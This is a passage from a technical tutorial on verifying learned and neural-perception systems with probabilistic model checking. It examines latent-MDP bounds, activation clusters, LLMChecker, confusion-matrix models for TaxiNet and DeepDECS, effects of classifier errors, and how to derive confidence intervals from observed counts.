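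These states are easy to understand, but the transition probabilities are estimates rather than bounds. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall may be driving towards it or away from it, and the chain assigns both cases the same probabilities for what happens next. The labels may also depend on the sensors. Dong and colleagues add noise to the robot's distance readings to test how well it copes, and they suggest using these readings to determine the risk level. If the program calculates the level from the noisy readings, more noise will change the labels as well as the robot's behaviour. In a simulator, an engineer can avoid this by using the true distance instead.

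### Learned codes with a bound on the error

If there are no equations and no obvious way to divide up the states, a neural network can learn the grouping. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train a network called an encoder to turn each state into a short string of bits. Each string is a state of a small MDP, called the latent MDP. Other networks learn its transition probabilities and rewards, and a new policy learns to imitate the original one using only the bits. Imitating a large policy with a simpler one is called distillation.

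The distilled policy can run in the real environment. At each step, the encoder converts the current state into bits, the policy picks an action based on those bits, and the system carries it out. The guarantees apply only to the distilled policy, so they don't cover a product that ships with the original one.

The main guarantee for reachability limits the average difference between a value in the real environment and the corresponding value in the latent MDP:

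E |Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ γ · L / (1 − γ)

- φ(s) is the string of bits that the encoder produces for the real state s.
- Q(s, a) is the discounted probability that the event happens in the real environment if the distilled policy starts with action a in state s. Q̄ is the same quantity in the latent MDP.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A run that reaches the event after t steps counts as γᵗ instead of 1.
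- L is the transition loss. For a real state and an action, it compares the true probabilities of the next string with those in the latent MDP, and takes the largest difference for any set of strings. L is the average of these differences.
- E is also an average. Both averages weight states by how often the distilled policy visits them in the long run.

If L is 0, the two models agree on every state that the policy regularly visits. The factor γ / (1 − γ) accounts for small errors building up over many steps. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 99, so L must be about 0.001 for the bound to be 0.1.

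### How tight the bound is in practice

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) improved the training method and measured the losses on five standard control tasks, such as CartPole, in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The fourth column of the table gives the value of the formula above for their losses, and the last column gives the discounted probability of failure they computed in the latent MDP.

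| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound on the error | Computed failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 39.6 provides no information, and neither do the other four bounds. A smaller discount factor γ would tighten the CartPole bound, but the bound falls below 1 only if γ is below 0.71. An event ten steps ahead would then count for about 3% of its probability.

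The latent models may be much better than these bounds suggest, because the measured loss overestimates L. L is hard to estimate from recorded runs, so Delgrange and colleagues measure a larger quantity instead. At each step, they subtract from 1 the probability that the latent MDP gave to the string that came next. If the next string is partly random, even a perfect model has a measured loss above zero.

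This effect can be large. Suppose the docking robot's latent MDP were an exact copy of its four-state chain, with a new trip starting after each docking or collision. The model would have no errors and the true L would be 0, but the measured loss would average 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48 from "clear" and 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18 from "near". The average over whole trips would be 0.27, so at γ = 0.99 the formula would give an error bound of 26.8.

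The guarantee is also limited because it is an average over the states that the policy visits, while a requirement usually concerns one initial state. A second bound applies to two real states that share a string. It multiplies γL / (1 − γ) by the sum of the reciprocals of the two states' frequencies. If each state occurs once in 1,000 steps, that sum is 2,000. Dangerous states are usually rare, so the bound is weakest for them.

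The other limitation is that the computed value is discounted, while the formula `P<=0.08 [ F "collision" ]` refers to an ordinary probability, in which a late collision counts as much as an early one. The discounted value for CartPole, 0.032, corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.032 if failures happen almost immediately, but about 0.24 if they happen around step 200. An engineer who compares the discounted value with the 0.08 limit could therefore approve a policy that fails three times as often as permitted.

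Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward in the latent MDP with the average from real runs. The values differed by 0.04 for LunarLander and 3.7 for CartPole. This comparison is better evidence than the bound, but a model that predicts rewards well can still predict failures badly. Counting discounted failures in the same runs would test the value in the last column directly.

The 2024 paper *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* combines this approach with reinforcement learning in a procedure called WAE-DQN. WAE-DQN produces the latent model and a policy for it together, which removes the need to distil a finished policy afterwards.

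### Where the labels of a latent MDP come from

The proof of the bound assumes that the encoder φ preserves labels, meaning that s and φ(s) always have the same labels. A trained encoder might well violate this assumption by mapping a collision and a near miss to the same string. Delgrange and colleagues prevent this by reserving one bit for each label. The program evaluates the original labelling function on the real state and copies the result into the reserved bits, and the encoder sets only the remaining bits.

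This requires a labelling function for the real states before training starts. For CartPole that is easy, because the state is four physical quantities and "unsafe" means that the position or angle is outside its limits. For a robot that sees only camera images, we would still need a way to tell which images show a collision. If that method misses a quarter of the collisions, the error carries over to the latent MDP. The bound doesn't cover this error, because it concerns only how closely the latent MDP matches the environment as labelled.

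The copied labels are exact for states that the program has encoded, but the latent MDP must also predict the labels of the next state. Delgrange and colleagues give an example with three bits, where the first means "goal" and the second means "unsafe". From the initial state, the true chain goes to the goal with probability 1/2 and to each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4. The 2021 method predicted each bit independently, with probability 1/2 for each of the first two. It therefore assigns probability 1/4 to a state that is both "goal" and "unsafe", which does not exist, and another 1/4 to states that are neither. The 2023 method predicts the bits in sequence, each depending on the earlier ones, so it can represent the true chain.

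Properties can only refer to the reserved bits. If CartPole has one label, eight of its nine bits have no name, and a formula can't distinguish between states that differ only in those bits. To find out what a string stands for, an engineer can use the decoder, a network that converts the string back into a typical real state, such as a cart near the left edge with the pole almost upright. Like a cluster centre in ICU-Sepsis, the decoded state may differ from many of the real states that share the string.

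### Naming groups of activations

A network's activations are the numbers that its units produce while it processes an input. They are available for any trained policy, and situations that the network treats similarly tend to have similar activations. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) grouped the activations of a network that plays video games and named the groups by inspecting them. ARLIN, a toolkit from 2023, applies a similar idea to assurance, where engineers look for weaknesses in a policy before deploying it.

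For the docking robot, an engineer would record the activations on many trips, cluster them and look at the camera images in each cluster. If all the images in a cluster show a person close by, the engineer might name that cluster "near". Counting the transitions between clusters then gives a Markov chain, with the cluster names as its labels.

How far an engineer can trust such a name depends on what they checked. If they looked at 20 randomly chosen images from the cluster and saw a person nearby in all of them, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of the cluster fits the name. Other clusters may also contain many images of people nearby, and a formula such as `F "near"` would then miss the runs that pass through those clusters. The engineer therefore needs a second sample from outside the cluster, and the images in both samples should come from trips that were not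 used for the clustering. The person judging the images should ideally not know which cluster each one came from, since knowing that an image was labelled "near" makes it easier to count a doubtful one as a match.

Careful inspection can't fix the clusters themselves, because activations reflect what the network detects, which may not be what is there. If the robot's network fails to detect people in dark clothes, its activations beside such a person will resemble those in an empty corridor, and these moments will end up in the cluster named "clear". The label is wrong in the situations where the robot is most likely to hit somebody. A chain built from these clusters could show a very low risk of collision from "near", because the people the network misses are not counted there.

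A misnamed cluster matters less when people use the clusters to explore a policy, because it wastes some of an analyst's time and looking at more images may correct it. A probability computed from the same cluster has no such safeguard. For safety properties, labels such as "collision" should come from a source other than the policy's own network, such as a bumper sensor or the simulator's record of everyone's position. The clusters can still serve as the states if the engineer splits any whose members have different labels.

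An engineer can also start from the label and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the activations. This needs examples that people or sensors have already labelled. The engineer can easily measure a probe's accuracy on new examples, whereas a name chosen by looking at images has no error rate. But a probe can only use information present in the activations, so it may also miss the people in dark clothes.

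### Generated text as states

A language model also has internal activations, but its output is text that people can read. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses this text as the state. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give every possible next token a probability. The paper's tool, LLMChecker, starts from a given phrase and builds a Markov chain of possible continuations.

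A full tree of continuations would be enormous, because each step has thousands of possible tokens. LLMChecker therefore adds tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a threshold α, or until it has k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to an end state that stands for all other continuations. It repeats this for each new text up to a chosen length.

The labels come from rules that the user chooses. A rule gives each text a whole number, such as its similarity to a protected passage, and the property refers to that number. In one test, the phrase was "Lolita, light of my life," from the opening of Nabokov's novel, and the query was

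`P=? [ F (step=5 & similarity>90) ]`

The result is the probability that the text is very similar to the original after five more tokens. Storm returned 0.06 for Gemma-2B and 0.33 for Gemma-7B, two small models from Google.

These states have two advantages over activations. Anyone can read a state and judge whether its label is right. The Markov property holds exactly, because the state contains all the text so far and the model's next-token probabilities depend on nothing else. But the number of states grows quickly, because two different texts never share a state. Even though LLMChecker kept at most 15 tokens per step, five tokens from Mistral-7B produced about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours.

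The meaning of the labels depends on the rules that assign them. One rule counts words associated with men and women, and Gross and colleagues interpret a surplus of male words as gender bias. Under this rule, completing "The player won because" with "he trained hard" would presumably count as biased. One such sentence isn't biased, although a large difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" might be. The sentiment labels come from another trained model, so they contain that model's errors.

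### The probability that LLMChecker leaves out

The end state makes "eventually" properties look less likely than they are, because a run that enters it can no longer satisfy the formula. With α = 0.9, the chain may lose up to 10% of the probability at each step, and more if the limit of k tokens applies first. After five steps, as little as 0.9⁵ = 0.59 may remain. If the other 0.41 is lost, the true probability could be from 0.06 to 0.47 for Gemma-2B and from 0.33 to 0.74 for Gemma-7B. These ranges overlap, so the results make it likely that the larger model copies more but do not prove it.

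The results for gendered words show that the loss is real. For Gemma-2B and the phrase about the player, Gross and colleagues report a probability of 0.0020 that male words predominate at some point within five tokens. With almost no limit on k, the same query for two tokens gave 0.005. Anything that happens within two tokens also happens within five, so the true five-token probability must be at least 0.005, more than twice the reported value.

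For "always" properties, the missing probability can determine most of the result. In a test of readability over ten tokens, LLMChecker kept at most three tokens per step. The probability that the text stayed above a readability threshold throughout was 0.0158 for Gemma-2B and 0.0000 for Llama-2-7b. Gross and colleagues conclude that Gemma-2B's text is slightly more readable. But if the end state counts as unreadable, as these low values suggest, a run must avoid it ten times in a row. A model that wrote only readable text would score 0.66¹⁰ = 0.0157 if its retained tokens had a total probability of 0.66 at each step. The difference between the two models could therefore come from how evenly they spread probability over tokens.

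The remedy is to label the end state and make a second query. If "rest" marks the end state and "hit" the texts of interest, then

`P=? [ !"hit" U "rest" ]`

is the probability that a run leaves the model before a hit. Adding it to the result for `F "hit"` gives an upper bound on the true probability, and the result itself is a lower bound. If the two are far apart, the user should raise α and k.

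Statistical model checking would often be simpler. With 10,000 generated continuations, it estimates the probability that a rule is satisfied to within 0.014 with 95% confidence, which is precise enough to tell 0.06 from 0.33. It also leaves out no tokens. LLMChecker is better for rarer events because it adds up exact probabilities.

### Markov chains from hidden activations

A tree of texts becomes unmanageable after a few tokens, so it can't represent a whole conversation. DeepStellar and LUNA instead build Markov models from a network's hidden activations. DeepStellar does this for recurrent networks, which update an internal vector after each input, and LUNA does it for large language models. Both group similar vectors into a limited number of states and count the transitions between them. Thousands of different texts can pass through the same state, so the model stays small however long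 the outputs are.

Unlike with text, the Markov property may not hold, and an engineer has to name the states afterwards. For example, reviewers can mark each output as true or false, and the engineer can then label a state "risky" if most of the outputs that passed through it were false.

Like the formula that selects a "near" state by its risk of collision, this label can't explain the risk, though it can be useful for a warning system. To learn something new, the engineer would have to test the label on other outputs, or ask about something the reviewers judged separately, such as whether the model corrects a false statement later in the same answer.

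## Labels that come from an imperfect classifier

A robot's "near" or "collision" label, like LLMChecker's sentiment labels, may come from a trained model such as a classifier, which assigns each input (a camera image, for example) to one of a few classes. Classifiers make mistakes, and how a mistake affects the computed probability depends on who uses the label.

Suppose the docking robot slows down near a person only if its camera network detects them, and the network misses 10% of people. The robot then fails to slow down in one encounter out of ten, so its risk of colliding from "near" is 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.028 instead of 0.02, and the risk for the whole trip rises from 0.013 to 0.018. Because the missed detections cause actual collisions, the error belongs in the model's transition probabilities. The label "near" in a formula still refers to where people actually are.

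Now suppose the robot doesn't use the camera, and an analyst runs the same network over recordings of its trips to label them. If the network misses a person, the mistake doesn't change how the robot drives or how dangerous the trips are, but it makes the analyst compute the wrong probability for them.

### From a confusion matrix to transition probabilities

Developers usually test a classifier on images whose true class they know and record the results in a confusion matrix. This is a table that shows, for each true class, how often the classifier reported each possible class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn this table into a Markov chain. They fix the true class x, and for each state s of the system and each report y they look up which state the controller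 would move to. The probability of a transition is then the total probability of the reports that lead to it:

P(s, s′) = Σ C(y, x), summed over all reports y that take the system from s to s′

Here C(y, x) is the probability that the classifier reports y when the truth is x.

In their example, a car drives towards a stretch of pavement that contains a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before that stretch if it contains a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. When a pedestrian is present, the classifier reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, an object with probability 2/15 and nothing with probability 3/15.

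A car that starts at its top speed of 10 can lose only one unit of speed per step. It slows down when the classifier reports a pedestrian or an object. To stop for the pedestrian, it needs one of these reports in each of the first nine steps and a pedestrian report in the last. The classifier is right two times out of three, but the car stops with probability only (12/15)⁹ · 10/15, or about 0.09. The paper gives 0.895, which is ten times too high.

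Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall (the share of pedestrians it reports) and precision (the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct). Raising one usually lowers the other. With higher recall, the car stopped more often, both for pedestrians and when there were none. The requirements rule out both missed stops and unnecessary ones, so an engineer cannot satisfy them all by maximising recall alone.

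### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A controller then uses these estimates to steer straight, left or right.

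The model has five positions (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and three headings (straight, left and right). The value −1 marks an error, which means more than 8 metres from the line for the position `cte`, or more than 35 degrees off course for the heading `he`. The two properties are

```
P=? [ F cte=-1 ]
P=? [ F he=-1 ]
```

Both refer to the aircraft's true position and heading. The controller has only TaxiNet's estimates, which the model stores in separate variables. The researchers calculated the probabilities of these estimates from 11,108 test images. The counts for the heading are:

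| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives the transition probabilities. For an aircraft heading right, the PRISM program contains the line

```
[] he=2 & v=1 & pc=2 -> 0.377:(he_est'=0) & (pc'=3)
   + 0.107:(he_est'=1) & (pc'=3) + 0.516:(he_est'=2) & (pc'=3);
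```

The variable `pc` keeps the estimate, steer and move steps in the right order, and `v` records whether the image passed a check. The program contains no images or neural network, so PRISM solves it in a fraction of a second.

The check rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of 5,554 images to find activation patterns associated with large errors. If a new image produces one of these patterns, the system takes another image, and it stops after ten failures in a row. About 82% of the test images passed. On these, TaxiNet's accuracy was 76% for heading and 66% for position, compared with 70% and 62% on all images.

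The paper presents its main results as graphs, but the printed program is small enough to work out by hand. The table gives the results for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within three steps | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Turns too far within three steps | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Average number of steps before either error | 46 | 87 |

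With no step limit and no check, the aircraft in the model is certain to leave the taxiway or turn too far, with probability 0.46 that it leaves the taxiway first and 0.54 that it turns too far first. These figures are of little use for predicting how a real aircraft would behave, because the model has no unit of time and its dynamics are crude. A single unnecessary turn moves the aircraft from the centre line into the next position, and without the check this happens in 39% of the steps that start on the line with a straight heading.

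Comparisons within the model are more informative. The check roughly halves the probability of either error. About 99% of the 0.009 comes from drifting off to the right, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading 96% of the time but a right heading only 52%. The overall accuracy of 70% does not show this difference. More training images of aircraft heading right would probably help more than the same number of images chosen at random.

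The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent. If glare on the lens spoils both estimates, they will be wrong together more often than the model assumes. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a single confusion matrix for pairs of position and heading would be more precise. It would have 15 rows, compared with five and three in the separate matrices, and fewer images in each row.

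### Letting the controller use the check

In the taxiing system, the check only decides whether to use an image. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) also gives the check's result to the controller. Its method, DeepDECS, makes a separate confusion matrix for each result and searches for a controller that responds differently to reliable and unreliable reports.

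In one example, a robot may meet another moving agent between two waypoints. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait. One check is whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. On 49,000 test samples, the network was right in 95% of the cases that met this threshold but only 56% of those below it. The table shows how often each combination occurs.

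| True situation | "Collision", confident | "No collision", confident | "Collision", unsure | "No collision", unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 0.410 | 0.032 | 0.496 | 0.063 |
| Not on a collision course | 0.029 | 0.579 | 0.195 | 0.198 |

Each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding, as transition probabilities must. The paper's worked example instead divides each count by the number of samples with the same check result, which makes each row add up to 2. The general definition, which the table follows, is the one to use when copying the method.

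The robot had to have at least a 0.9 probability of finishing its journey without a collision, and the researchers looked for the best trade-offs between safety and travel time. The controllers came closest to those for perfect perception when they used both this check and a second one, which tests whether small changes to the input would alter the prediction. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check cannot make the best achievable controller worse, because the controller can ignore the check.

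For comparison, they designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. These controllers performed better than expected under that assumption because the network reports too many collision courses. In the model, 25% of encounters are on a collision course, but according to the confusion matrix, the network would report a collision course in 39% of encounters, mostly because of false alarms.

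The printed program for this robot also has an error in a handwritten label. The variable k starts at 1, which means "on a collision course", and the program labels a state "collision" if k is 1 and the robot is free to travel. With probability 0.2, the robot finds no other agent nearby and goes straight to such a state. The program would count this as a collision even though there is nothing to collide with, so no controller could finish safely with a probability above 0.8. Since the paper reports controllers that reach 0.9, the researchers presumably ran a different version.

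### When only the analyst's labels are wrong

Suppose an analyst labels each step of a recorded run "unsafe" or not with a classifier that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe steps. If the errors are independent, a run of 100 safe steps appears to violate `G !"unsafe"` with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095

If a classifier has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, independently of other steps, a safe system will seem to fail in 9.5% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. With no step limit, it will seem to fail in 100% of runs, however rare the false alarms are. Keeping apparent failures below 1% of 100-step runs requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per step.

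Missed dangers make the probability of danger look lower than it is. If each danger lasts one step and the classifier misses 10% of them, a true probability of 0.05 appears as 0.045. If the limit lies between these two values, the model passes a check it should fail. The direction of the error also depends on the formula. For example, false reports of "docked" make `F "docked"` look more likely than it is.

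Both kinds of error usually occur together. Let a be the probability that the classifier labels at least one step of a safe run "unsafe", and d the same probability for a run that contains a real danger. If p is the true share of dangerous runs, the share that appears dangerous is

r = p · d + (1 − p) · a

With p = 0.05, 100 steps and the error rates above, a is 0.095 and d is 0.909, so r is 0.136. The analyst would report nearly three times the true risk. Solving the equation for p corrects this:

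p = (r − a) / (d − a)

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.13% and the analyst assumes 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 0.081 instead of 0.05.

Wrong labels also distort the transition probabilities when an algorithm learns those from the labels. Suppose people come near the robot or move away in 0.5% of steps, and the classifier mislabels 1% of "near" frames and 1% of "clear" frames. The label then changes in 2.5% of steps, so the learned chain switches between "near" and "clear" five times as often as the robot's surroundings do. Some errors are easy to spot. For example, if a crash always ends the trip, a "collision" label followed by normal driving must be a false alarm.

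A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in ordinary language, can supply labels for which nobody has trained a classifier. An analyst could ask it whether each frame shows a person within one metre of the robot. The analyst still has to measure how often the answers are wrong, using frames that people have labelled. Rewording the question may change the answers, so the analyst should repeat the measurement after doing so.

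### Errors that last for many frames

All these calculations assume that a mistake on one frame doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. This is rarely true, because successive camera frames are nearly identical. If the classifier mistakes a poster of a person for a real person in one frame, it will probably do so in every frame that shows the poster.

Suppose the false alarms still affect 0.1% of frames but come in bursts of 20. A safe run of 100 steps then has about a 0.6% chance of containing a false alarm, compared with 9.5% if the errors were independent. But correlation also makes the classifier more likely to miss a danger entirely. If it misses 10% of frames independently, it will miss a danger in all five frames that the danger lasts only 0.001% of the time. If it tends to miss the same people in every frame, that probability could be as high as 10%.

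An analyst can avoid the assumption by measuring errors on whole runs. People label a sample of complete runs, and the analyst counts how many safe runs the classifier marks as dangerous and how many dangerous runs it marks as safe. This gives a and d whatever the pattern of errors within a run. These values apply only to runs of similar length and to the formula the analyst used.

Correlation also changes the results when the system acts on the labels. In Badithela and colleagues' example, the pedestrian does not move and the car approaches along a straight road. If the classifier gave the same report in every frame, the car would stop with probability 0.67 instead of 0.09, because it would stop whenever that report was "pedestrian". For the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues multiply the failure rates as if the images were independent, so the probability that ten in a row fail the check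 is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million per step. They take the low probability of giving up as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well. But if an image fails because of a shadow on the taxiway, another taken a moment later will probably fail too.

A more realistic model gives the classifier memory. For instance, a variable could record whether the network is currently failing to detect the person in front, and would rarely change during an encounter. Estimating how long such errors last requires labelled video, because separate test images contain no information about duration.

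Classifier errors can also mislead controllers that combine several observations. Engineers can model these controllers with a partially observable MDP, in which the controller sees only observations that depend on the hidden state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list autonomous systems with unreliable sensors as one use of such models. Suppose a person is present with probability 0.5, and a detector is right 90% of the time whether or not someone is there. After three reports of "nobody", a controller that treats the detector's errors as independent calculates the odds that a person is present as 1 to 729. If any mistake in the first report would be repeated in the other two, the three reports give no more evidence than one, and the odds are 1 to 9.

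### Distance, fog and dusk

A single confusion matrix also averages over conditions that affect how well the classifier works. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study one such condition, distance. They tested an emergency braking system that used the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car started at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from a parked car, and crashed in 330 of 500 runs.

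To predict this figure, they divided the distance into bins and measured the detection rate in each. Models that used these rates as exact probabilities never produced a range that contained the true probability of stopping safely, whatever the bin width. Cleaveland and colleagues instead gave each bin an interval that allows for the limited number of images, and widened it by the amount that a fitted curve changes between the near and far ends of the bin. With these intervals, the computed range contained the true probability for every bin width, though wide bins gave very wide ranges.

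Their proof guarantees this with high probability if the fitted curve captures how much detection varies within a bin. But the 181,000 images they used came from only 500 approaches to the same red car, and they computed the statistical intervals as if every image were independent. The intervals also capture only some of the correlation between frames. The model checker can use the lowest detection rate in every frame, but if this rate is above zero, the model cannot represent a car that the detector misses throughout an approach. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also replaces the single values in the confusion matrix with intervals, to block unsafe actions while the system runs.

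Intervals calculated from test images do not cover weather that the images leave out. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a representative set of images and conditions that do not change over time. Suppose the docking robot works outdoors, and its network misses 2% of people in clear weather and 30% in fog. If 5% of the test images show fog, the confusion matrix gives a miss rate of 3.4%, and the computed risk for a trip is 0.015. On a foggy day the risk is nearly twice as high, at 0.028, for every trip until the fog lifts.

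An engineer can handle this by measuring a separate confusion matrix for each condition and adding the weather to the model as a variable that keeps its value throughout a run. If the engineer leaves the choice of weather open, as in an MDP, Pmax gives the risk in the worst weather the model includes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) likewise divides verification into scenarios and names changing environmental conditions as one reason perception is hard to model.

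Another option is to update the controller during operation. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) criticises DeepDECS for assuming that the network's training data represent real operating conditions, and proposes a version that computes new controllers while the robot works. To update the confusion matrix, however, the robot has to find out which of its recent classifications were wrong. If it fails to detect a person and hits them, it can learn of the error from its bumper, but it gets no such evidence if it happens to avoid them.

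## How sampling error and merged states change the computed probability

A model with correct labels can still give a wrong probability if its transition probabilities were estimated from too few observations, or if one state covers situations with different risks. More data will fix the first problem, but it won't separate situations that the model treats as one state.

### From counts to a range of risks

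Suppose the docking robot's model comes from 160 recorded trips. The robot left the "clear" state 250 times and came near a person 100 of those times, and 10 of the 100 approaches ended in a collision. These counts give the same probabilities as before, 0.4 and 0.1, and a collision risk of 0.0625 for the whole trip.

By chance, the ten collisions could have been six or fifteen. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard calculation for counts, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.049 to 0.176 for the collision probability q per approach. Putting both ends into x(clear) = 0.4q / (0.6 + 0.4q) gives a trip risk between 0.032 and 0.105. The limit of 0.08 lies inside that range, so we can't tell from these data whether the robot meets its requirement. The robot meets it only if q is below 0.130, and it would take about 500 approaches with the same collision rate to bring the upper end of the interval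 below that value.

This treats the 0.4 as known, but it is also an estimate. Two intervals are both right with at least 95% confidence if each has 97.5% confidence, because the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances of being wrong (the union bound). The intervals are then 0.33 to 0.47 for coming near a person and 0.044 to 0.188 for colliding, and the trip risk is between 0.021 and 0.144. Counting collisions directly over the 160 trips gives a narrower range, 0.030 to 0.112. The model's range is wider because it covers the case where both estimates are off in the worst direction at once. With 1,000 estimated transitions, each interval would need 99.995% confidence to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

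In the robot's PRISM program, with the 0.4 held fixed, the line for "near" becomes

```
[] s=1 -> [0.824,0.951] : (s'=0) + [0.049,0.176] : (s'=3);
```

Storm supports interval models as well, as Volk and colleagues describe.

### Transitions that nobody has observed

If the robot completes 30 trips without a collision, a collision rate of 0.095 per trip, which is above the limit of 0.08, is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence, because 0.905³⁰ is 0.05. It takes 36 trips without a collision to rule out a rate of 0.08, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.001.

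A chain learned from plain frequencies does not show this uncertainty, because it gives a collision probability 0. If the 30 trips included 20 approaches, smoothing as in ProbGuard gives a collision probability of 1/22 per approach and a trip risk of 0.029. The robot passes, but the figure depends on the 1 added to each count. An interval computed from the same 20 approaches allows a collision probability of up to 0.139 and a trip risk of up to 0.085, so it does not establish whether the robot passes.

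Smoothing and intervals both require knowing that the transition exists. This is obvious for a collision but may not be for a state that an algorithm built from clusters or codes, and then no amount of data can settle a question that has no time limit. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and a finite run of tails cannot distinguish the two cases.

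We can rule out unobserved transitions if we assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If that minimum is 0.01, then 299 visits to a state without observing a given transition rule it out at 95% confidence. This assumption is reasonable for a die or a randomised protocol, but it is hard to defend for accidents, which can have any probability, however small.

### Chains that amplify small errors

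An error in one transition probability can cause a larger or smaller error in the final result. For the docking robot, the resulting error is smaller. If the collision probability per approach is really 0.11 instead of 0.10, the trip risk rises by only 0.006.

In *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020) construct a chain in which small errors in the transition probabilities cause a large error in the computed probability. In the robot example, the chain could describe a machine that patrols a landing at the top of some stairs. At each step it finishes its patrol with probability 0.001, falls down the stairs with probability 0.001, and otherwise carries on, so it falls on half of its patrols. If the learned chain has 0.0005 for falling and 0.0015 for finishing, both estimates are within 0.0005 of the truth, but the computed risk of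 falling is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The machine stays in the same state for 500 steps on average, and the small error applies at every step.

Their theorem limits this growth. Take two chains with the same possible transitions, and let η be the largest total difference between their probabilities in any one row. The probabilities of ever reaching a target then differ by less than

ℓ · η / C

where C is the smallest probability, over all the states from which a run might still reach the target, that the run settles the matter within ℓ steps. It does this by reaching the target or by entering a state from which it no longer can. On the landing, C is 0.002 for a single step and η is 0.001, so the bound is 0.5 and the actual error is 0.25. The docking robot either docks or collides within two steps with probability 0.64 from both of its undecided states. An error of 0.01 in the collision probability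 makes η equal to 0.02, and the bound is 0.0625, about ten times the actual error. The theorem treats the two chains alike, so an engineer can calculate C from the learned chain without knowing the true one.

Bazille and colleagues turn this into a PAC bound that holds for all formulas of CTL at once. CTL is a logic similar to PCTL, but with "on every path" and "on some path" in place of probability bounds. Their algorithm records runs, smooths the counts and stops once the runs have visited every state often enough. They also give a rule that needs fewer observations but covers only one property, the probability that a system fails before it returns to its initial state. The table shows how many transitions they had to observe for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

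| States in the chain | For one failure property | For all CTL formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 191 | 1,463 |
| 3 | 991 | 4,159 |
| 30 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 64 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| 200 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

The 64-state system has nine components that fail and get repaired. Checking a formula about what happens after all nine have failed requires many visits to that state, which rarely occurs. The probability of total failure is easy to bound, because a state that never appears in 1,386 observations clearly has a low probability.

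The proof for all CTL formulas has a gap. The theorem requires a limit on the sum of the errors in a row, but the stopping rule limits each error separately. In the 200-state system, every state has 200 equally likely successors and receives about 400 visits on average, so the errors in a typical row add up to about 0.5, not 0.1. The gap doesn't matter for states with two successors, because a slightly tighter version of the proof only requires a limit on half the sum. For states with many successors, the engineer should limit the sum directly.

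Bazille and colleagues also prove that no such guarantee can cover all LTL formulas. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5, but the learned model puts the probability at 0.499. An LTL formula can list every sequence of N tosses with at least 49.95% heads. When N is very large, the formula's probability is close to 1 for the coin and close to 0 for the model. An engineer therefore has to choose the properties before asking whether a learned model is accurate enough.

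### Intervals when there are choices

In an MDP, the intervals also affect which policy looks best. Suppose the robot has approached people 100 times at normal speed, with 10 collisions, and 10 times at low speed, with none. The point estimates of collision risk are 0.1 at normal speed and 0 at low speed, so slowing down looks better. But low speed has been tried so few times that its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.31, while the interval for normal speed ends at 0.176. A robust policy minimises the risk under the worst values in the intervals, so it would keep to normal speed.

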